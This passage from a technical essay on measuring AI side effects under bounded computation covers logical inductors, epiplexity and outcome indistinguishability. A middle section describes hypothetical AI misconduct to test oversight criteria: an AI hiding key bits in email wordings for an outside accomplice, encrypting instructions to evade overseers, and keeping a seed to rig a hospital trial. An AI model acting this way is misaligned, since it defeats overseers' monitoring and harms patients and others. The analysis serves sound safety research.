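where A ranges over all procedures that run within t steps and make at most q trials. The state of the world s includes the key, and the evidence e includes it only if the agent has it. Writing out the bounded distance, with T now ranging over the sets that a test can recognise within t steps, shows what the formula measures:

I(t, q) = max over A and T of | Pr[F(s, A(e)) ∈ T] − Pr[F(s, a₀) ∈ T] |

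It is the most that any agent with this budget could change the probability of any recognisable kind of outcome.

For an agent without the key that has made no trials, I is negligible, as the reduction shows. A single trial changes this. Suppose the agent wants the first lamp on, which half of all settings achieve. It tries a setting, then repeats it if the lamp came on and picks a new one otherwise. This succeeds three times in four, an advantage of 0.25 over the baseline. With the key and 1,000 simulations, the agent can almost always get the first seven lamps on, which would happen by chance once in 128 times, and I is about 0.99.

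Those figures show how strict the formula is. Anyone who can reach a light switch has an I close to 1, since they can choose whether the room is lit. The formula measures power, so a criterion that forbids a high I would rule out nearly all useful work. The criterion could be loosened by considering only harmful targets. The panel world has one, the open gate, and a designer who tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood could allow about 1,000 trials or simulations. The criterion then becomes a limit on search, which an engineer could at least enforce. But the designer has to list the harms, and one attraction of penalising impact in general was that it avoided such a list.

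Another way is to replace the maximum over procedures with the procedure the agent actually uses. An agent that could flood the valley but picks its settings for other reasons then gets a low score. But to calculate the score, the reviewer has to know how the agent chose, and they can't learn that from a single action.

The choice between advantage and bits also matters here. A search of a million steps is worth 20 bits whether it raises a chance from one in a million to 63% or from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 10¹², but the advantage is large in the first case and practically zero in the second. The advantage seems the better measure for deciding whether an agent has done harm. The number of bits is more useful for noticing that an agent has been trying, even when it is still far from succeeding.

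Any fixed budget goes out of date as agents get faster. Bitcoin deals with this by adjusting its mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, raising it if those blocks took less than two weeks and lowering it if they took more. In November they took 13 days, and the software raised the difficulty by 7.61%, after lowering it by 9.13% at the previous adjustment. The rule works because every success is public, so the software can infer how much searching the miners are doing. An agent that simulates a billion settings in private and then acts once gives its overseers no such signal, so they would have to meter its computation directly. They also couldn't offset better searching by shrinking the target, as Bitcoin does, because nobody can shrink the set of outcomes that would flood a valley.

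### What the agent knows and the judge does not

In all these cases, a judge could at least recognise the target, because the gate opens or the hash starts with a long run of zeros. An agent with a secret can reach its target without giving the judge even that evidence.

In the earlier example, an AI overwrites a hospital's file of random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator, and the case for excusing it depended on the generator's seed being destroyed. If the AI keeps the seed, a judge who examines the file will still find nothing, but the AI now knows which treatment the next patient will get before the doctors do. It could arrange for the frailest patients to reach the desk just when the file assigns them to the treatment the AI wants to discredit. The earlier guarantee that the pseudorandom file could not noticeably change any rate or total covered only people and machines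 that work from the file alone, so it does not cover an AI that also has the seed.

An AI can also hide secrets in ordinary choices. Suppose an AI writes emails for a company and shares a key k with an accomplice outside. To send the accomplice one bit, the AI drafts an email m and computes the first bit of Fₖ(m). It rewords the draft until this matches the bit it wants to send, then sends the email. This takes two drafts on average, so the AI can send a new 128-bit key in 128 emails by writing about 256 drafts. The AI might have written any of these emails anyway. As long as it has plenty of equally good wordings to choose from, and encrypts the hidden message first so that its bits look random, no efficient test without k can distinguish these emails from innocent ones.

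In both examples, the bounded distance between the agent's world and the baseline is negligible for any reasonable t, and more computing time would not help the judge. The agent and the judge have different information, so an outcome that looks like noise to the judge may be readable to the agent. The same is true of the panel of 128 lamps once the agent has the key. Any pattern without an obvious meaning, such as one that an accomplice downstream has agreed to watch for, looks random to the judge.

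### Tests that receive the agent's internal state

The repair is to give the tests whatever the agent has. Let z be a record of the agent's internal state at the moment it acts, including its keys, its plans, the results of its trials and the action it has chosen. The impact of an action a is then

Δₜ( (F(s, a), z), (F(s, a₀), z) )

A test now takes an outcome and the agent's state as input. The outcome comes from either the agent's action or the baseline, and the states of the world and the agent are the same in both cases.

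For an agent that has neither the key nor any record of the setting it picks, the distance stays negligible. The test in the reduction ran the agent, so it had access to everything in the agent's memory, but this access did not help. If the agent repeats a successful trial, z contains the earlier result, and a test can check whether the same pattern has come up again. If the agent knows the key, a test can take k and a from z, compute Fₖ(a) and compare. If the agent kept the seed of the hospital's file, a test can rerun the generator. In these three cases the advantage is close to 1.

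Keeping z the same on both sides stops knowledge alone from counting as impact. An agent that has read a barometer may know rain is coming when the judge does not. But the rain comes whether or not the agent acts, so the agent's knowledge doesn't help a test distinguish the two sides.

One drawback of the repair is false alarms. An agent that knows the key but flicks the switches at random gets almost the maximum score, because a test can still compute the pattern from k and a. So does an AI that harmlessly encrypts a customer's message with the customer's own key. The agent could have worked out the outcome in advance in both cases, but it wasn't steering toward it.

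Taking the record earlier, before the agent makes its random choices, would avoid penalizing the aimless agent. If the panel runs on AES, the pattern for a randomly chosen setting is perfectly random even to someone who knows the key. But an early record would not contain a seed that the AI generates afterward and keeps. The designers have to choose between penalizing agents for effects they did not aim at and missing secrets created after the record was taken.

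Reading z is also difficult. The state of a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and a key could be spread across them in a form no one recognises. In principle, a test doesn't need to find the key, because it can run a copy of the agent from the recorded state and let the copy use the key. This requires t to be at least as large as the agent's own budget. In practice, the copy might not cooperate. The definition also refers to the best possible test, but overseers have only the tests they can think of. By recording z, overseers would also collect every password and key the agent handles for its users, and anyone who stole these records could do whatever the agent can.

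Secrets outside the agent are harder still. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message that only the recipient can read. An AI could encrypt instructions to an accomplice this way, erase the original and send the encrypted version. From the record, overseers could tell that the AI had chosen those bits, but even the AI could no longer say what they meant. To recover the meaning, the overseers would need the accomplice's key or a record of everything the AI had ever held in memory.

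## Logical inductors and the digits of pi

The bounded distance is a maximum over every test that runs within t steps, but overseers can run only the tests they think of. A criterion would be easier to apply if one program could replace all those tests and give the probability of each outcome. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, construct a program that comes close to this in the very long run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to check, such as claims about distant digits of pi. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk.

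### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory gives every claim about a digit of pi probability 0 or 1. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because anything implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. A reasoner who obeys them must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation.

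Philosophers call this requirement to know every mathematical fact *logical omniscience*. The ideal reasoner meets it by definition, but a bounded reasoner can't, so it needs some other rule for being reasonably uncertain about mathematics.

One argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who objected in 1990 that this standard is too demanding, since a bookie can win by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. For example, somebody who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money from anyone who offers odds on it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookies whose strategies are efficient programs.

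### Prices, traders and exploitation

A logical inductor works day by day:

1. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

2. The inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%.

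3. *Traders* buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that works out its orders for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n.

4. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that simple logic and the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit.

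A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the theorem appeared on the list, and would gain 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose φ costs 20 cents, ψ costs 30 cents, and the list shows that at least one of them is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

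A trader's orders also have to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise a trader could buy the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, leaving it with no stable price. If the orders change gradually from buying to selling, the trader does neither at some price in between.

To build an inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into one firm, which takes on more of them each day and caps their losses. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm can gain only a tiny amount. No single trader can gain without limit, because the firm would then gain without limit too. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as a theoretical ideal.

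### Statements that look random

Take a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write out, each of which is either provable or refutable. A *selection rule* gives the ith statement a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and its weights must add up to infinity. (Garrabrant and colleagues call it a divergent weighting.) The rule may depend on the inductor's prices up to day i, provided that it does so continuously and that an efficient program can write out the formulas. Let Thm(φᵢ) be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it isn't. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* over a class of selection rules if, for every rule in the class,

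Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ Thm(φᵢ) / Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ → p as n → ∞

In other words, no rule in the class can pick out statements that are true more or less often than p in the long run. The theorem is that if the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over all the selection rules just described, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth statement on day n.

To see why, suppose that the price keeps falling clearly below p. A trader can buy each time this happens, while never holding more than one share in total of statements it has not yet seen settled. Its purchases form an allowed selection rule, so in the long run a proportion p of them pay $1. The trader paid less than p for each share, so its profit grows without limit while its risk stays limited, which no efficient trader can achieve against an inductor. If the price keeps rising above p, a trader can sell instead.

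The definition concerns only how often the selected statements are true, whereas cryptographic pseudorandomness covers every efficient test of a whole string.

Garrabrant and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if late digits of pi are hard to predict, an inductor learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7". The example fails if taken literally, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know the digit by day n and the price would approach $0 or $1. Their formal example instead uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and for n = 4 it has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The statement is still short, even though the digit it describes is far too hard to compute.

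If no allowed rule can select a group of these digits in which 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten, the price on day n approaches 10 cents. That condition is an assumption. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer wrote in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that they knew of no result on whether anyone can guess even the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

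### A candidate definition

The theorem suggests a definition of an unpredictable effect. In a world whose rule F and state s are known, like the ten-year scrambling machine with the valve, let φₐ be the statement that action a leads to an outcome in the set T, such as the valve opening. The agent's effect on T is unpredictable if the inductor's price for φₐ is the same, within some tolerance, for every available action, including the baseline. Neither Garrabrant and colleagues nor Oesterheld and colleagues propose this definition, which extends their work to a question they did not address.

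If the inductor prices the valve at 50 cents whether the agent types 16 or 17, the agent is excused. This agrees with Armstrong's rule of estimating each probability first and then subtracting. But the inductor is a separate program, so the agent can't lower its score by choosing not to look at a map. If the state of the world is only partly known, the designers can condition the prices on whatever evidence they choose, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices also form a logical inductor.

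The inductor can also learn a pattern long before it can check each case. Suppose a quirk of the scrambling rule makes the valve open for every number ending in 7, but the only way to confirm this for a particular number is to run the machine. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can list a sequence of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. They compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones. So once the inductor has learned the pattern, an agent that types 17 can no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody had time to run the machine.

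As in the poisoned city example, the definition has to cover totals as well as single events. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in which the parity of one distant digit of pi settles the first statement, the parity of another settles the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. The right price for each statement is 50 cents, but a billion in a row may all be true or all be false.

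An agent could cause harm in this way. Suppose each of a million homes has an independent 50% chance of a power cut tonight, and the agent rewires the grid so that all of them lose power if some distant digit of pi is even and none do if it is odd. The price of a cut at any one home stays at 50 cents, but the price of "more than 600,000 homes lose power" rises from almost nothing to 50 cents. The prices must therefore agree for every set T that an efficient test can recognise.

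### No guarantee at a finite date

The theorem concerns the limit as n grows, and places no bound on how long the prices take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor remains one even if someone ruins its prices on day 23, for instance by setting them all to zero. The same is true of the first trillion days, so a developer could choose an inductor that gives every statement the same price throughout them, which would excuse everything its agent did in that time. The designers would have to name one particular inductor, and the criterion alone would give them no reason to trust its prices on any given day.

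We also can't wait until the prices are certain to be good, because no program can calculate when that will be for every statement. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a date after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement was provable. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price outside some margin after that margin's date. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

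The specific algorithm does limit how much each trader can win, but the limits are enormous. The firm gives the kth trader on its list, with a loss limit of b dollars, a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The hundredth trader, with a loss limit of one dollar, gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹, and the proof allows it to win up to about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If only this trader had detected a pattern in an agent's side effects, and each trade earned it 10 cents, the inductor could misprice those effects about 10³² times within the proof's limit.

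Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more practical version for a limited subject, which would use a collection of simple, fast traders and find the prices with standard approximation methods. They leave open whether it would work. A low score from it would be weak evidence, as with any other failed test.

### A deadline before the action

In the limit, the price of every provable statement goes to $1 and the price of every refutable one goes to $0. If the definition used these final prices, the inductor would agree with the ideal reasoner about every computable outcome, and the agent would be responsible for the valve after all. The definition therefore needs a deadline. If n is the last day before the action and a₀ is the baseline, the condition is

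| Pₙ(φₐ) − Pₙ(φₐ₀) | ≤ ε

for every recognisable set T and some small tolerance ε. An inductor's "day" is a stage of computation rather than 24 hours, so choosing n is much like choosing the limit t in the bounded distance.

Whether a digit of pi is predictable can depend on the date. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that the record stood at 300 trillion digits from 2 April 2025 until StorageReview and Micron reached 314 trillion after nearly 110 days of computation on a single server. According to ScienceAlert, StorageReview announced the result in December 2025. Suppose that in June 2025 an agent started a machine that would open a valve if the 310-trillionth digit was even. The record computation at the time didn't include that digit, so an engineer with a week to spare could only have guessed. By the end of the year, the answer was available. An agent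 that started the same machine in 2026 couldn't claim that the effect was unpredictable, but one that used digit number Ack(5, 5) still could, even after any realistic growth in computing power.

A deadline also gives an agent an incentive to rush, because it could act an hour before a calculation was due to finish. To counter this, the designers could count any computation that the agent could reasonably have waited for, as well as any that it had already done in private. If someone works out after the action, say in the third year, that the ten-year machine will open the valve, leaving it running is a new decision with its own deadline.

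### Actions that are never taken

For the valve machine, φₐ is plain mathematics, so the deductive process can settle it by running F, whether or not the agent takes action a. Nobody has such an F for a city. An inductor would have to learn from observation, and the natural substitute for the price of φₐ is a conditional price,

P(φ | a) = P(φ and a) / P(a)

Here φ is an event such as "more than 8,500 people die this year", and a is the statement that the agent takes the action. Before an inductor has learned how "and" works for these statements, it might price "φ and a" at 12 cents and a at 1 cent. The ratio of these prices would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1. They also set it to 1 whenever the price of a is zero. As a result, if the inductor is certain that the agent won't take an action, "nobody dies" and "everybody dies" both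 have a probability of 100% given that action.

Small positive prices can also mislead, as Garrabrant (2017) shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10 units of reward, taking whichever the inductor's conditional prices favour. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money and bets that taking the 10 would turn out worse. The agent then takes the 5, which voids the bets that depend on its taking the 10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round, so the agent may keep taking the 5 for ever without producing any evidence that would correct the prices.

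An impact measure is especially vulnerable to this problem because its baseline is usually something the agent does not do. Suppose the AI whose poison raises a city's yearly deaths from 8,000 to 9,000 always runs. Bets on what would happen with the AI off are then never settled. A rich trader could keep the price of "more than 8,500 people die" near $1 both with the AI on and with it off, and the poison would appear to have no effect.

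Garrabrant considers making the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that all the bets are sometimes settled. He objects that a single bad action could be disastrous. A random action may also have different consequences from a deliberate one, for example because other people could have predicted the deliberate one.

His first objection is much weaker for the baseline, since switching an AI off for a random day is usually safe. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, an unstable gas occasionally blocks the AI's start signal, which would serve this purpose if it happened often enough to learn from. But a day without the AI would not reveal effects that build up over years, and releasing poison at random to learn its effects would still be too dangerous.

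### Decisions with hard-to-predict payoffs

Oesterheld and colleagues develop a theory that doesn't define rewards for the options an agent doesn't take. The agent faces a series of decisions and sees only the reward of the option it chooses. In their opening example, one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

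In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total reward from these tests must fall further and further below the total promised.

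Suppose that in round t the agent can take either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi or a known amount xₜ. One hypothesis always recommends xₜ, with a promised reward of exactly xₜ. Because the reward always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit, with a promised reward of 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 0.5 and xₜ, and its average reward has to match them. This requires the agent to almost always take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the known amount when xₜ is above it.

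The general theorem also uses selection rules, which are programs that use the available information to pick out rounds in advance. Suppose one option has payoffs rₜ with efficiently computable means μₜ. The payoffs count as random if no selection rule running within a given time limit can pick out an infinite set of rounds in which they differ from those means on average. If the limit matches the agent's running time and the agent covers all efficient hypotheses, its long-run average reward is at least the average of the μₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options with a guaranteed minimum payoff.

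Applying these results to side effects is again an extension, but they suggest that an agent should be held responsible for the average harm of its actions even when nobody can predict the harm each time. Suppose a chemical kills either nobody or 20 people each time an agent uses it, depending on a distant digit of pi, and the reward subtracts the deaths. Nobody can predict any single result, but an agent that kept using the chemical would cause an average of 10 deaths per use. If a harmless option reliably gives more reward than the chemical does on average, the agent has to do at least as well as the harmless option in the long run.

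The theory has no baseline, however, so it cannot be used to measure how far an action changes the world. It also considers only the reward of the current decision, not the consequences for later ones. Its guarantees, like the inductor's, hold only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could provide practical odds for betting on an unproved conjecture. In the meantime, the agent may have to test some hypotheses that recommend the chemical, and each test could kill 20 people.

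## Measuring how random an effect looks to a bounded observer

A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit, but an overseer has only a fixed amount of computing time to judge an agent. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed two quantities that depend on a time limit. *Time-bounded entropy* is how much of a record still looks random to a reasoner (their "observer") limited to t steps. *Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is how much structure the same reasoner can learn from the record. They designed both to compare training data for AI models, so using them to judge side effects goes beyond their original purpose.

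### The shortest description that runs in time

Suppose an engineer has to send a colleague a record y of what happened, written as n bits. She first sends a program P that gives every possible record a probability, and then a code for the actual record. With a good code, a record of probability P(y) takes about log₂(1/P(y)) bits, or 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand record. A longer program can capture more patterns and so shorten the code. Consider all programs that can calculate these probabilities, and draw random samples from them, within t steps. Let P* be the one that minimises the expected total

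|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(y) ]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two quantities are the two parts of this total:

Sₜ(y) = |P*| (epiplexity)

Hₜ(y) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(y) ] (time-bounded entropy)

A record of n fair coin tosses has an entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because the program that assigns every record equal probability is very short. A record that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either, while a large collection of chess games has a lot of both.

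Allowing more time never raises the total, since every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But either part can rise while the other falls.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, and suppose that no efficient test has an advantage above ε against it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for reasoners limited to polynomial time,

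n − 2 − nε < H(G(seed)) ≤ n + c

S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε

where c is a small constant. The output has nearly as much entropy as n coin tosses, and there is almost nothing to learn from it.

The proof turns a good description into a test. To save j bits on an n-bit string, a program must give it a probability of at least 2^−(n−j). Probabilities add up to 1, so the program can do this for at most 2^(n−j) strings, a fraction 2^−j of the total. Running the program to check for this saving is an efficient test, so at most a fraction 2^−j + ε of the generator's outputs can pass it. Summing these bounds over j = 1, 2, …, n gives an expected saving of at most about 1 + nε bits.

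Suppose a million bits are generated from a 128-bit seed, with ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, and that the bound holds at this fixed size. Then nε is about a trillionth of a bit, and the bounded reasoner's entropy is at least 999,998 bits. Even an advantage of one in a million would lower this by only one bit. A reasoner with unlimited time can try every seed. A program that does this is little longer than the generator's code, perhaps a few thousand bits, and leaves at most 128 bits of entropy.

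The result depends on averaging over all seeds. For one particular file, a program could contain the seed, which adds 128 bits to its length and leaves no entropy. The definition uses the best program that runs within the time limit, whether or not anyone could find it. The panel of switches and lamps has a secret key that never changes, so for a long record of its behaviour, the best program has the key built in and predicts every lamp. The panel then counts as predictable even for a bounded reasoner who could never discover the key. Finzi and colleagues use a program of this kind in their proof that distributions with high epiplexity exist. A safety criterion would therefore have to average over every secret that the reasoner lacks.

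### Experiments with simple deterministic rules

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, and treat each trained network as a program. They count the arithmetic needed to train and use it. The network's final prediction error gives the entropy. The quick method estimates epiplexity by adding up how far the error was above its final level throughout training. A stricter method trains a second network on the first one's output and takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimates are usually several times higher, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal for each batch of training data with little computation, so it would be hard to train an agent directly on a penalty of this kind.

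Several of the experiments use *elementary cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. A table with eight entries therefore specifies the whole rule. In the main comparison, a network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

- Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, and both quantities were low.
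- Under rule 54, the error kept falling as training went on. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity high, because the rule produces moving shapes whose collisions a network can learn.
- Under rule 30, the error never improved. Entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity close to zero, the same result as for a pseudorandom generator.

Predicting one row of rule 30's output exactly takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 table lookups, so the whole test set of 100 million cells takes about five billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. Finzi and colleagues nonetheless describe the output as intractable to predict with limited computation. The largest network in their comparison has roughly 28 million parameters, and training it on 100 million cells takes more than 10¹⁶ operations. An appendix to the same work shows that if an efficient program can compute an outcome from an input, the entropy of the outcome given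 the input is at most a constant. By that definition, rule 30 has almost no entropy here. The experiment measured what these networks learned, which was far less than the time limit allowed.

In separate experiments over shorter periods, the networks predicted rule 30's result almost perfectly after four steps and after eight. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one type of network can distort their estimates. They expect the errors to be minor in most cases, but for rule 30 over 48 steps, nearly all of the estimate is error.

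Another experiment shows how suddenly an estimate can change. Some networks had to predict rule 54's row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row (16 rows in all). With little computation, the direct method worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the moving shapes. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step method suddenly became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks had learned to simulate the rule. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, so an overseer who had tried only those versions would have missed the drop.

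Two further experiments separate missing information from missing computation. In the first, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of a 32-cell row and trained a network to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. With h cells hidden, the error eventually fell to h bits, the amount of information actually missing. The training needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as if the network were trying all 2ʰ possibilities. An overseer relying on the network's error before then would have overestimated how unpredictable the result was.

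The second experiment used the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The starting state was rounded to 10 bits, and networks had to predict the state 30 *Lyapunov times* later. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, and each one removes about 1.4 bits of information about the starting state. Networks given the rounded starting state predicted no better than networks without it. The networks still learned which states the system visits most often.

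### Why high entropy does not excuse an effect

High time-bounded entropy is not enough to excuse an effect. If deaths are independent, a record of who dies in a normal year in a city of a million has an entropy of about 67,200 bits. The poison that kills 1,000 unknown people there raises this to about 74,100 bits. The deaths become harder to predict person by person, so a rule that excused high-entropy effects would count the poisoning in the AI's favour.

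A record can also be almost entirely random and still show what matters. Finzi and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of the information in a large set of small photographs is random at the computing budget they used, mostly because nobody can predict exact pixel values. People can still tell whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck.

Entropy alone also doesn't measure change from a baseline. Suppose a river is certain to flood its west bank, and an AI diverts it so that it is certain to flood the east bank instead. The entropy is zero in both cases, even though the AI has changed which homes are flooded.

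### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that does make a comparison. They begin with a set V of predictors that a reasoner is able to use, such as all networks of a certain size. The entropy of an outcome y relative to V is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves:

Hᵥ(y | a) = min over f in V of E[ log₂ 1/f(y given a) ]

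Here a is something the predictor sees first, and Hᵥ(y) is the same quantity when it sees nothing. The *usable information* that a gives about y is the improvement:

Iᵥ(a → y) = Hᵥ(y) − Hᵥ(y | a)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's measure of information. If V is restricted, computation can create information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. In Xu and colleagues' example, an intercepted, encrypted message in principle contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader can use only the decrypted text.

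If a is the agent's action and y is its effect, Iᵥ(a → y) measures how foreseeable the effect is on a continuous scale. With the ten-year machine, whose valve opens for half of all numbers, the number typed gives an engineer with a week 0 bits about the valve and an ideal reasoner 1 bit. If a new method let the engineer predict the valve correctly 75% of the time, the value would be 0.19 bits, and at 99% it would be 0.92 bits. An overseer could watch this figure rise from year to year and act before the effect became fully predictable.

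Usable information is an average over actions, though, so it can be tiny even when a rare action is disastrous. If one action in a million floods a valley and anyone can tell which one, the average is only about 0.00002 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version that measures a single case by comparing the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome with and without knowing the action. For the action that floods the valley, this probability rises from one in a million to certainty, a gain of about 20 bits. The pointwise value can also be negative, when knowing the action lowers the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome.

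Neither version measures how bad the outcome is. A flood and an effect on a lamp can each measure 20 bits, so designers would still have to weight the outcomes by harm.

The amount of usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. If the outcome is a one-way function of the action, a bounded observer can learn a great deal about the outcome from the action, but almost nothing about the action from the outcome. An agent could then foresee its effect, while investigators who saw only the effect could not work out what the agent had done. Finzi and colleagues found a similar gap with eight steps of rule 30. Their networks predicted the final row from the first as well as theory allows, but did persistently worse at recovering the first row from the last.

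Xu and colleagues also prove that an overseer can estimate usable information from a sample. If V is not too rich and the errors are bounded, the estimate's precision grows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as much data makes it about 10 times as precise. The guarantee covers only the predictors in V, so if none of them can simulate rule 30, a larger sample just makes the overseer more certain that the rule looks random to those predictors.

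Finzi and colleagues object that V limits only the time needed to make a prediction, not the time needed to find a good predictor. Their own estimates include training time. Which limit a safety criterion should use is a policy choice. If only prediction time is limited, the agent is responsible for any effect that a well-prepared expert could have foreseen. Including training time in the limit would excuse the agent for effects that nobody had time to learn to predict.

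### What the tests may see

Usable information is based on prediction error. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, instead ask whether anyone could refute a prediction. They study programs that give individuals a probability, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Many of the predicted events happen only once, so no one can directly check whether 30% was the right figure for a particular patient.

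Their solution is to let the predictor produce imaginary outcomes. For each patient i, it flips a coin that lands on "survives" with the predicted probability. A test then sees the patient's file with either the real outcome o or the imaginary one o′. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if every test A in some chosen class satisfies

| Pr[A(i, o) = yes] − Pr[A(i, o′) = yes] | ≤ ε

The world may be completely deterministic. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half to die, but no efficient test can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes every efficient test, and no bounded reasoner has grounds to correct it. Applied to the valve, this approach gives the same answer as a logical inductor's price, but with a guarantee for tests of a stated size.

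Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a predictor, using the example of a medical board that audits it. The table shows how large a predictor their methods need for tests of size s, ignoring constants. For code access, the tests' size may grow as a fixed polynomial in the lengths of the patient's file and the predictor's code.

| Level of access | What the board gets besides files and outcomes | Size of a predictor that passes |
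|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | s/ε² |
| Sample | The predictor's figure for each patient in the files | s/ε² |
| Oracle | Its answers to q questions about any patients, real or invented | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Code | The program itself | d^(2^(1/ε²)), where a patient's file has d bits |

To build the predictor, Dwork and colleagues start with a rough guess and look for a test that can distinguish its outcomes from real ones. They adjust the predictions to defeat that test, then look for another. Each adjustment moves the predictor at least a fixed amount closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after about 1/ε² rounds. With oracle access, each round's tests have to query the previous predictor q times, so every round multiplies the predictor's size by q. For ε = 0.1, the predictor is 100 times the size of the tests without oracle access, and 10¹⁰⁰ times their size with oracle access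 and ten queries.

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real process is, as *Supersimulators* (2025) also notes for related constructions. A predictor can even pass tests larger than itself. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that this is necessary when tests can read the predictor's code, because a test that reads all of the code must be larger than the predictor.

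Oracle access is powerful because the board can use the predictor as a calculator. To check a hard case, it asks about several easier cases and combines the answers, which takes far less work than solving the hard case directly. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor that withstands such questions must sometimes be very large, assuming that a certain counting problem on networks is as hard as it seems. A standard reason for believing that assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which failed in October 2026. A weaker version of their result needs only the milder assumption that some problems solvable with modest memory have no fast randomised algorithm.

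They conclude that auditors should be able to question a predictor as well as see its past predictions. Auditors who must ask all their questions before seeing the disputed case can do no more than auditors with sample access. An investigator who wants to know whether an AI foresaw an accident should therefore be able to question it after the accident.

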